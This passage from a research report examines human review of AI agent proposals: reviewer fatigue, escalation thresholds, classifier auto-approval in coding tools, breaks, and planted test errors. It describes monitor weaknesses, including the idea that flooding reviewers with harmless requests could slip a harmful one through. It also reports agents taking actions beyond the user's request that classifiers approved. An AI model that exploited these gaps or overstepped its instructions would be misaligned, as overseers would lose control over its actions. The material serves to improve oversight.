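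Low stakes would have added to this, as the formula for the best threshold predicts, and so would prompts that all look alike. Time on task is the least convincing explanation of the difference. Most of the screening experts worked for more than two hours without a reliable drop in catches, and the Swedish nurses' ratings hardly changed after six. These results don't rule out time on task, because neither group had to stay attentive while something more attractive was available.

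No study has varied these conditions together, so the ranking rests on comparisons between different people doing different work. A direct test could give the same commands to people who only review and to people who are also coding, make bad commands rare for some and common for others, and randomize when each bad command appears. With one test command per person, about 105 people tested early and 105 tested late in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 5%. Showing that the fall is steeper in one condition than in another would take considerably more people. The researchers would also have to vary how quickly the prompts arrive, because otherwise the number of prompts answered and the time spent would rise together.

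## Can sending more proposals to a person make oversight less safe?

Whoever sets up an AI agent chooses its escalation rate, the share of its proposals that goes to a person. Raising this rate gives reviewers more chances to catch mistakes. But if they catch less as prompts pile up, a harmless proposal also uses attention that they may need later for a dangerous one.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

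Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this idea into a formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

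Turan then ran a simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Simple rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulated system allowed actions below a cut-off score and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. A low cut-off tires the reviewer, while a high one lets dangerous actions run without review. The safest cut-off lay between the extremes at each capacity.

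| Capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages have little bearing on real use because Turan chose hard cases. Two-thirds of them count as dangerous, whereas most real permission prompts are probably harmless. Of the 83 "dangerous" actions, 52 were ones that only needed somebody's approval, such as deploying software to a test server. The order of the actions also affects the percentages. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, the formula would give about 52% let through under full escalation with a capacity of 25, so more of them probably came late.

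### Ten dangerous proposals among a hundred

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100, they catch every dangerous proposal in the first 25, an average of 59% in the next 40 and 20% in the last 35. The overall catch rate is 55.6%, or about 5.6 of the ten.

Now suppose a filter passes on only 30 proposals, nine of them dangerous. The reviewer is barely past capacity at the end and catches about 8.9 of the nine (99%). One dangerous proposal runs without review, but total misses fall from 4.4 to 1.1. The filter also raises the share of dangerous proposals in the queue from 10% to 30%, which may help further, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

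The result depends heavily on how steeply the catch rate falls, so the next table repeats the calculation for other reviewers. For the screening experts, it uses the English breast screening figures, which imply a catch rate of about 71% at the start and 68% at the 100th case. For Anthropic's testers, it uses an assumed catch rate of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

| Reviewer | Caught when all 100 go to the reviewer | Caught when a filter passes on 30, nine of them dangerous |
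|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Catches everything and never tires | 10 | 9 |
| Breast screening experts | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic's testers | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The filter does harm when reviewers are as steady as the screening experts, because it keeps one dangerous proposal from them and does almost nothing to preserve their attention. It helps the testers slightly, but they miss most of the dangerous proposals they see with or without it. Filtering helps most when a reviewer starts out excellent but gets worse quickly, as Turan's formula assumes.

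Whether filtering helps also depends on how many dangerous proposals the filter misses. If the 30 proposals it sends include six of the ten dangerous ones, the reviewer in Turan's formula catches 5.9, slightly more than the 5.6 caught under full review. The reviewer catches only 5.0, fewer than under full review, if the 30 include five.

Where proposals can wait, reviewing the 30 suspicious ones first and the other 70 afterwards does better under the formula than the other two options. The reviewer still catches the same 8.9, because fatigue from the later reviews can't affect the earlier ones, and also catches, on average, 0.4 of the remaining one. A team with time to review everything could order pull requests or benefit appeals this way, but not commands that an agent needs to run one after another.

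Turan assumed the reliability curve instead of fitting it to human data, and describes the result as a reason to run a human study. The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, and it leaves out recovery during breaks. If real reviewers tire this way, someone could flood them with harmless requests to get a harmful one through.

### Busy reviewers who are not tired

Too much work can mean less checking even without fatigue, as with the code reviewer who received 2,400 lines a day. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait in line. Time spent checking one draft delays everything behind it, so as the line grows, it becomes efficient to check only the riskier drafts, and to check them less thoroughly. Some missed errors then come back to the same team as repair work.

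Suppose a task takes exactly 30 minutes by hand. With AI, a person checks a draft in ten minutes, but 5% of drafts contain an error that escapes and takes five hours to repair. The average is 10 + 5% × 300 = 25 minutes per task, a saving of five minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait before work on a task begins:

wait = arrival rate × average of (task time)² ÷ (2 × share of time the team is free).

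If tasks arrive at random, one every 40 minutes on average, the average wait is 45 minutes by hand and about 2 hours 43 minutes with AI. The occasional five-hour repair delays every task behind it, and it raises the average wait sharply because the wait depends on the square of the task time. If 10% of drafts contained an error that needed such a repair, the average task would take 40 minutes, as long as the average gap between arrivals, and the line would grow without limit.

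The model in *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) leaves out human error, so sending too many cases to experts causes delay but doesn't make them miss errors. The best policy still sends fewer cases as the backlog grows, and more as the AI becomes less reliable. These two needs conflict when a failing AI produces many doubtful cases, and beyond a certain point no policy can control both the error rate and the backlog. Delay is therefore a reason to limit escalation even without reviewer fatigue.

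### Learning when to hand over a case

In Turan's simulation, the cut-off stays the same throughout the session. A system could instead send fewer cases as the reviewer tires. Researchers working on "learning to defer" train AI systems to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to give to a person. Earlier methods treated people's accuracy as constant. For example, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each fraud analyst gets, but in its model an analyst is as accurate on the last case as on the first.

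Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let accuracy change with the number of cases a person has handled. Their system, FALCON, learns from simulated people who first warm up and then tire. If n is the number of cases so far, accuracy follows two formulas:

- up to the peak: start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n at the peak)²
- after the peak: floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n at the midpoint)))

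The second formula describes an S-shaped decline, and k sets how steep it is. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 images, accuracy would peak at the 10th image the person handles and be halfway through its decline at the 75th.

At each step, FALCON receives the current image and the number of images the person has already classified. It then either classifies the image itself or passes it to the person, which adds one to the count. During training, it earns a reward for each correct answer, whether its own or the person's. A growing penalty pushes the person's share of cases back whenever it goes outside set limits. To have the AI decide about 40% of cases, for instance, Zhang and colleagues set these limits at 55% and 65%. The count never falls during a session, so the system can't learn when to offer a break.

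The main score is roughly the average accuracy across every division of work, from all human to all AI. FALCON scored highest on all four image collections, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On one of them, a set of everyday objects, Zhang and colleagues also varied how quickly the simulated people tired.

| Simulated people | FALCON | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely tire | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
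| Tire normally | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Tire rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

When people barely tired, tracking their workload helped little, and dividing the work was no better than giving it all to one side. This matches the worked example above, in which filtering did not help steady reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a curve from a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases. But they applied the curve to simulated people classifying images of colon tissue. The curve is much steeper than the English experts' decline of about three percentage points over 100 cases, so FALCON would probably gain less with them. The simulated people make errors at random, regardless of how hard the image is. Real reviewers presumably tire more on difficult cases and miss more of them, so a system that hands over mainly difficult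 cases could wear them out sooner than the model predicts.

### A classifier first, then a person

Makers of coding agents have taken a simpler approach and cut escalation to almost nothing from the start of the session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

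The AI reviewer reduces the escalation rate from 7.2% to 0.03%. A person who can do 25 reviews would reach that limit after about 350 actions under manual approval, and after more than 80,000 with the AI reviewer.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code works in a similar way, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) describe an optional mode of this kind that Amazon has added to its coding tool Kiro. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the technical guide for Codex, gives the exact rule for when repeated refusals stop the agent.

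| Tool | What the AI reviewer judges | When repeated blocks or doubt bring in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex, Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | After three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Kiro, "Approve for me" | Actions that the user's own rules don't cover | Whenever the reviewing model is unsure |

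One argument for these designs is that the few questions users still get are worth answering. In tests on its own employees' work, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a user who gets a question after 20 blocks in a shorter session has good reason to read it. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off checks altogether, and even a mediocre classifier is better than no checks. In one week of Kiro data, the tool asked for permission before 15.8% of actions and users approved 97.1% of the requests, but 13.4% of sessions began with all approvals switched off.

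Under Kiro's rule, the user reviews individual actions that the model marks as doubtful, where a person's judgment is most likely to help. Claude Code and Codex mostly bring in the user after the agent has run into trouble several times. By then the user may have been away from the session for an hour, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do before deciding.

### Errors that reach nobody

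The main objection to all three designs is that a person never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly approves. Some actions don't reach the classifier at all. *Measuring the Permission Gate* stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Because of these unchecked edits and the classifier's mistakes, 81% of the actions that overstepped the user's request went through. Of the actions it checked, the classifier approved 70.3% of the overstepping ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

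The type of mistake strengthens the objection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could clarify this in seconds, but these designs don't give them the chance.

However, the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that ordinary users would catch few of these misses. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands and let 116 through. According to Anthropic, testers refused only six of those 116, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, while interrupting people as often as before. Testers refused a larger share, 15%, of the commands that the classifier blocked,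 so the two tended to miss the same commands.

More careful reviewers would have stopped about 70 more commands, raising the total to 96%, if they had caught 60% of the 116, as Yan's participants did with actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action with care. But such reviewers would have to check every harmless command just as carefully, because nothing marks the commands that the classifier got wrong.

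## Do breaks, rotation and workload limits help?

A person who checks every command has to stay attentive for as long as the agent keeps working. Airports, hospitals and laboratories have tried to sustain this kind of attention with compulsory breaks, task rotation and workload limits. Few of their rules seem to be based on measurements of accuracy in the job itself.

### How much does a short rest restore?

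Mackworth had some observers alternate half-hours on his clock test with half-hours of rest. Klein and Feltmate report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline in detection. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, Mackworth's results led him to recommend shifts of no more than 30 minutes for work that needs constant watching.

Much shorter pauses can also help. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the light, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both changes. In the same year, McCormack found that an interruption after 40 minutes sped up people's responses, and that longer interruptions sped them up more.

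*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested a break of one minute and 46 seconds. In the first of two experiments, 266 students watched small ovals flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 mm from the centre instead of 20 mm. After nearly two minutes, some rested while others carried on. Discrimination, measured by A′, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in the group that rested and fell from 0.908 to 0.883 in the group that carried on. The difference is modest, and part of it could come from a change in the students' threshold for pressing the key, which also affects A′. But the rested students also slowed less, by 18 milliseconds compared with 70.

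Helton and Russell showed the students a countdown of their remaining rest because people who don't know when a break will end may have to keep watching for it, which is itself a monitoring task. A developer waiting for an agent's next permission prompt is in much the same position.

The students worked for only 53 seconds after the break, so the experiment shows little about how long the benefit lasts. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest made people respond faster straight afterwards, but no significant benefit remained by the end of the session. The same team had earlier found no significant benefit from a five-minute rest. They also cite a study by Lim and Kwok in which performance recovered more fully after longer breaks but then tended to fall faster.

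Pooling many studies hasn't produced an ideal length either. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of very short breaks, covers 22 studies. In those that reported how long people worked before the break, the time ranged from two minutes to four hours. In 12 of the 22, the comparison group also had a break or free time.

In *Give Me a Break* (2011), the University of Illinois promoted a bolder claim, that any kind of brief break can improve concentration. The claim came from a study led by the psychologist Alejandro Lleras. The theory was that people doing a monotonous task gradually lose focus on its goal, and that briefly setting the goal aside restores that focus. Helton and Russell disputed this in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012).

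Breaks also did not help in a task that resembles passport control. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) asked 25 students to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, for 1,000 pairs, with a five-minute break after every 200. Spotting a mismatch corresponds to rejecting a bad proposal, and it is how a passport officer stops somebody travelling on another person's document. The share of mismatches the students caught fell from just over 80% to about 50%. They also became quicker and less likely to reject genuine matches, but their ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) still fell, from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around the fourth. Students who had no breaks did about equally well, even though those with breaks were resting for one minute in every three by the end.

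Half of the pairs showed two different people, so the decline can't be due to mismatches being rare. It may be due to repetition, because the students saw the same 200 pairs five times, and each break came just before a new round. If familiar faces look more alike, or less suspicious, a five-minute break with a magazine would not change that. A group of 25 is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the breaks.

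### The 20-minute rule at airports

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who check X-ray images of cabin bags should normally stop after 20 minutes. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, but only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. They can do another job at the checkpoint during those ten minutes. The amendments in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) left this limit unchanged.

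The rule is expensive if screeners have no other work to do during their time off the X-ray. An airport needs 1.5 screeners per X-ray position with 20 minutes on and ten off, compared with 1.25 with 40 minutes on and ten off.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the 20-minute limit does not come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them it probably came from general vigilance research, in which performance often fell after about 15 minutes. They then tested longer sessions with baggage screeners at an international airport for four months, in the study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or about 20 minutes, and analysed those who had completed at least eight sessions. Software added a picture of a banned item to about one bag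 image in 45 and immediately told the screener whether they had caught it.

| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Simulated threats caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The two groups did not differ significantly in catch rate, hand searches or speed, but screeners varied so much that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in catch rate, calculated from the published averages and spread, runs from about 4.6 percentage points worse with long sessions to 4.2 points better. The study also compares sessions of 35 and 21 minutes, not 60 and 20. Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and recorded doing so in 129 of their 1,170 sessions.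 Their results don't show what would happen if an airport required everyone to screen for a full hour.

Within the longer sessions, the catch rate fell only when bags came quickly. At a pace one standard deviation above average, the modelled catch rate fell from about 87% early in the session to 81% late in it (one standard deviation either side of the average time). Only about 15% of images came at that pace or faster. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez, who studied sessions of up to 30 minutes at another airport. When screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it stayed level. The pace depended on passenger traffic in both studies, so the bags may also have been different in busy periods.

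Two laboratory studies support longer sessions too. In one, professional screeners worked for an hour, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work. The breaks made no difference to performance, but they reduced distress. In the other, novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wanted.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The 15 screeners who answered a survey put the ideal at about 32 minutes on average, and said the work became difficult after about 39. The evidence therefore does not particularly support a 20-minute limit, except perhaps when bags arrive quickly. It supports limiting the pace of work at least as strongly as limiting session length.

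The longer sessions may not work as well for reviewers of AI proposals, because the airport gave its screeners frequent test items and immediate feedback, which most of these reviewers lack. The 85% catch rate also covers only simulated threats that software had added to the bag images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover test in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock guns, knives and explosives, so real threats may be much harder to spot than simulated ones.

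### When a break brings back false alarms

Experts in English breast screening recalled fewer women as a session went on, but the number of cancers they found did not reliably fall. Breaks partly reversed the drop in recalls. After at least eight hours away, the experts' recall rate started at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. After a break of at least 20 minutes, it started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. They correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the day, 95.7% in the first 30 after a break of at least 20 minutes, and about 96.5% late in a long session.

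Earlier records show a similar pattern. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at one screening centre. The rate of recall for further tests was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten, but the sample was too small to show whether readers also found more cancers.

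Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude from the larger study that workplaces should let experts read without interruption for as long as they choose, instead of limiting continuous reading. This is sensible if the extra recalls after a break find no extra cancers. But if the published averages are right, raising the recall rate from its level at the 200th case back to its early level would mean recalling about 21 healthy women for each additional cancer found. Many doctors and patients might accept that trade-off.

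The advice also depends on reviewers being free to stop. The experts decided when to take breaks, and some may have taken one when they noticed their attention slipping, so their results don't justify making tired reviewers continue.

The same calculation for an agent's commands uses different numbers. Suppose a break lowers the threshold for refusing by 0.2 in people like Anthropic's testers. Their catch rate would rise from about 12% to 17%, and their false rejection rate would rise from the 1.9% assumed earlier to 3%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, they would refuse about 250 more safe commands for every extra dangerous one they stopped. At ten seconds each, those 250 refusals would take about 40 minutes.

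Extra caution after a break is more useful for irreversible actions than for routine edits. Forty minutes is a short time to spend saving a production database, but a long time to spend avoiding a mistake that takes five minutes to undo. False rejections also do much more harm if each one halts an overnight run, or annoys users so much that they turn the checks off.

### A hundred slides a day

Some rules limit the number of items reviewed rather than the time spent reviewing. In the United States, a technician may screen at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. The limit is proportionally lower for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. These limits allow an average of 4.8 minutes per slide.

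Congress passed the law behind the limit, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, in 1988, after newspaper investigations described laboratories that paid staff by the slide and missed cancers because people were examining far too many. Someone who examined 300 slides in eight hours would have 96 seconds for each. The minimum hours matter as much as the maximum number of slides, since otherwise a laboratory could have someone rush through 100 slides in a morning.

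The 100-slide limit is a legal ceiling. Laboratories may not use it as a target, and supervisors must set an individual limit for each person based on their performance. The number does not appear to come from an experiment that found accuracy falling beyond that point. To test it, researchers would have to vary people's daily volume and have someone else recheck the slides they passed as normal. Without such a test, the limit is best understood as protection against extreme workloads.

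A workload limit that suits one task is a poor guide to the right limit for another. English breast screening experts averaged about a minute per case without any clear loss of accuracy, a pace that would far exceed the American limit for slides. The 400-line limit for code review is not supported by measured catch rates.

A daily maximum would also do little for a developer who answers 50 permission prompts in ten minutes and has none for the rest of the day. An hourly limit would address that, but the agent would have to wait or proceed without approval once it reached the limit.

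### Does it help to change tasks?

Rotation gives people a change while they keep working, so it costs an employer less than rest. In the second experiment in *Rest is best*, 521 students did the oval task for about three and a half minutes, spent one minute and 46 seconds on one of five activities, then resumed the task.

| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 |
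| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Continuing with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Only the gain from rest and the loss from continuing were statistically significant. The order still fits what Helton and Russell predicted from resource theory. Remembering dots uses some of the same abilities as judging where an oval is, while remembering letters uses different ones. If Helton and Russell are right, a reviewer who switches from one kind of visual inspection to another will recover less than one who switches to writing or talking. However, the differences among the three substitute tasks are small and could be due to chance.

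In a more recent experiment, switching tasks helped at least as much as resting. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki gave 45 students the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through a session of about 30 minutes, some students watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a different attention test, and the others carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on.

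When the researchers compared the groups directly, the students who switched tasks declined significantly less than those who carried on. The advantage for those who rested was similar in size but could have been due to chance. The groups, of 13 to 17 people each, were too small to show which kind of break is better. A model of the students' choices and response times suggests that rest preserved their ability to recognise the digit that called for no response, while switching tasks made them more cautious. In every group, students' minds wandered more as the session went on.

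*Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) also reported benefits from both rest and a different demanding task. These results are hard to explain with the simplest version of resource theory and fit underload theories better.

Moving people to a new place without changing their task seems to help less. In their second experiment, Alenezi and colleagues moved 25 other students to a new room after every 200 pairs of faces, a remedy the UK's border force had suggested. The rooms looked much alike, as passport desks do. The students' catch rate still fell, from 71.7% around the first move to 64.3% around the fourth.

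The airport evidence doesn't show whether rotation works as well as rest. In the field study by Buser and colleagues, screeners in both groups either took a break or moved to another position after a session, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two. Variety alone may also not be enough to keep people attentive to an agent's commands. Anthropic's testers were already switching between a coding task and permission prompts, and they still let most of the dangerous commands through.

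### Sleep and exposure are separate problems

Recent advice on air traffic control has concentrated on sleep. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, by a panel of scientists advising the US aviation regulator (the FAA), analysed 700,000 individual work hours and days off from more than 10,000 controllers in January 2024. None of the panel's four most urgent proposals limits continuous time at a control position.

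Instead, the panel wants at least 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, and possibly more before a midnight shift. It also wants to end the 2-2-1 rotating schedule, in which shifts start earlier as the week goes on. Its other two proposals are to stop breaches of existing scheduling rules and to combine the FAA's scattered fatigue policies into one system.

This kind of rotation changes people's hours rather than their tasks, and it can cause fatigue instead of relieving it. An employer who alternates reviewers between day and night shifts to share the burden could worsen their judgment, even if every session is short. Radar operators and radiologists performed poorly at night, which supports the panel's emphasis on sleep.

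Limits on how long content moderators view disturbing material exist to protect the moderators' health, so they are not evidence that decisions made within the limit are accurate.

The two aims can also call for different schedules. A moderator who moves from violent videos to spam after two hours sees less violence but is still checking posts against a rulebook, so their time on task keeps growing. If the spam queue has a tighter time target, the move could even make their decisions less careful. A ten-minute break every half-hour might keep a moderator alert but still leave them watching more than five hours of violent videos in an eight-hour shift.

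## How should reviewers be scheduled and checked?

An organisation can borrow a schedule from airports or hospitals, but it cannot assume that its own reviewers will perform as well as the staff there, so it should measure their performance before setting a rota. To learn whether they miss more bad proposals late in a session, it has to know the right decision on some of the proposals they see.

### Planted errors

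Airports check screeners with threat image projection, the technique used in the study by Buser and colleagues. The software records which bag images contain a simulated threat, so an airport can track the catch rate through a session without waiting for real weapons.

The poor results of the undercover airport test suggest that real threats may be much harder to catch than simulated ones. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers' performance early and late in a session, or under different schedules, than for estimating how many real errors reviewers miss.

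Mitchell and colleagues propose the same technique for AI agents and call the planted items "canaries". A useful canary has to look like a mistake the agent might make. The best examples come from the agent's own history, such as the command that deleted remote branches when the user may have meant only local ones. Varying the difficulty also helps. A reviewer who misses an obvious error, such as a command to erase a database nobody mentioned, has probably not read the proposal. One who catches the obvious errors but misses more of the subtle ones late in the session is still reading, but either judges less well or needs to be more suspicious before rejecting a proposal.

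A planted error must do no harm if a reviewer approves it. A review team's software could block a planted command whatever the reviewer answers, then show the real command it replaced. A planted bug should go in a copy of the code that nobody can merge. For benefits decisions, an invented claimant is safer than an altered file, because a mistake with a real person's file could delay their payment. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind, but only where they neither impair the reviewers' performance nor affect members of the public.

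Planted errors should appear at random positions, and the same error should come early for some reviewers and late for others. Otherwise, when reviewers miss a hard error that happens to come late, the miss will look like a result of tiredness. If every fiftieth item contains a planted error, reviewers will soon learn to pay closer attention to those items.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not where they are. Knowing this will probably make them more suspicious, and the planted errors also raise the share of bad items, which tends to raise the catch rate. These effects help as long as the planting continues. If the organisation stops after a month of good results, those results no longer show how well its reviewers catch errors.

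### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in the first half of their sessions, and the organisation wants to know whether the rate falls to 60% in the second half. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level). The number of planted errors needed in each half is roughly

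n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 80% and 60%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80. Smaller falls need far more. The table assumes a team that reviews 600 real proposals a day and also sees 12 planted errors, six in each half of its sessions.

| Fall in the catch rate | Planted errors needed in each half | Working days to collect them |
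|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 | 14 |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 | 49 |
| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 | 182 |

The formula treats each result as independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, as do results for the same type of error. A careful team would therefore plan for a larger sample and compare each reviewer's early results with their late ones.

Planted errors work well for judging a schedule but poorly for judging an individual reviewer. With a seven-person team, it can take less than three weeks to detect a large fall in the share of planted errors caught. One reviewer sees fewer than two planted errors a day, so detecting the same fall in that person's work would take over four months.

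Checking a sample of past decisions is much slower. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate. If 1% of proposals are bad, a 10% sample of a day's 600 proposals contains 0.6 bad ones on average. At that rate, collecting the 160 bad proposals needed for the same comparison of 80% with 60% would take more than a year.

Past decisions are a better source for the false rejection rate, because nearly all real proposals are good. To detect a fall from 5% to 3%, the team needs about 1,500 good proposals in each half, which arrive within five days. Experts would then have to recheck only the 120 or so rejections to confirm that those proposals were good. If the catch rate and the false rejection rate both fall, reviewers are rejecting fewer proposals, good and bad, either because they now have to be more suspicious before they reject one or because they approve some unread. If only the catch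 rate falls, that suggests reviewers are getting worse at telling good proposals from bad.

### Blind second readings

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. A second reviewer can find other kinds by reading real proposals without knowing what the first reviewer decided. An organisation should choose some of the proposals for second review at random, because it can learn little about ordinary cases from a sample of difficult ones.

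Two independent readings also allow a rough estimate of how many bad proposals both reviewers missed. Suppose that first readers reject 40 bad proposals, second readers reject 36, and 30 proposals are on both lists. Second readers caught 30 of the first readers' 40, or 75%. If they catch 75% of all bad proposals, there must be 36 ÷ 0.75 = 48 in total. The two readers found 46 between them, so both missed about two, and the first readers' catch rate was 40 ÷ 48, or 83%. At a prevalence of 1%, collecting this many bad proposals would take around 4,800 double readings.

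The estimate fails if both readers tend to miss the same things. If the screen doesn't show the fact that makes a proposal dangerous, neither reader can catch it, and the calculation overstates how well both perform. The Norwegian breast screening figures have a similar fault because they leave out cancers that both radiologists missed.

Shared blind spots also limit how much safety a second reader adds. Two people who each catch 80% of bad proposals would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but only 89% if 10% of bad proposals were impossible to recognise from the screen. Shared loyalties can have the same effect. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. A colleague with the same incentives might approve the same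 unfair decision.

### Time per item, surveillance and gaming

Review time takes almost no effort to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

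None of these signals proves neglect. Crowd workers who checked questions and answers about images got faster without agreeing less with their colleagues, so a fall in review time may only reflect practice. Teams can use timing data to decide where to look more closely. If reviews in the last ten minutes of a session take half as long as those in the first ten, the team can plant more errors in both periods and check whether the catch rate falls too.

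Time is also easy to fake. If an employer requires at least two minutes per proposal, a reviewer can leave one open for two minutes without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, but colleagues may warn each other about them, or learn to recognise an invented claimant by an odd reference number. Reviewers can also raise their catch rate by rejecting anything doubtful, which is another reason to track false rejections. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may game the checks and that employers may use monitoring data to evaluate staff.

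This risk affects the quality of the data as well as people's working lives. Reviewers who expect punishment for missing a planted error have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones. The EDPS recommends that failures lead to a search for causes, "not scapegoating". A practical safeguard would be to report results by session length, time of day and type of proposal, and to show each reviewer's score only to that reviewer. Another reason to keep scores private is that each person sees too few planted errors for a reliable score. If a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% sees ten planted errors, they will miss at least four about 12% of the time by chance alone.

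### A protocol for a review team

The steps below are in the order a team would set them up. The last column gives the kind of evidence behind each step. Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing AI proposals.

| Step | Starting rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Let technical limits or a classifier settle proposals that need no person | Field data on the fall in volume; judgement on where to draw the line |
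| Group | Show small related actions as one plan, next to the user's request | Laboratory data |
| Limit the session | Stop after 45 minutes, or sooner if attention slips | Field data from airports and screening; the exact number is judgement |
| Rotate | Rest or do a different kind of work for at least ten minutes | Laboratory data |
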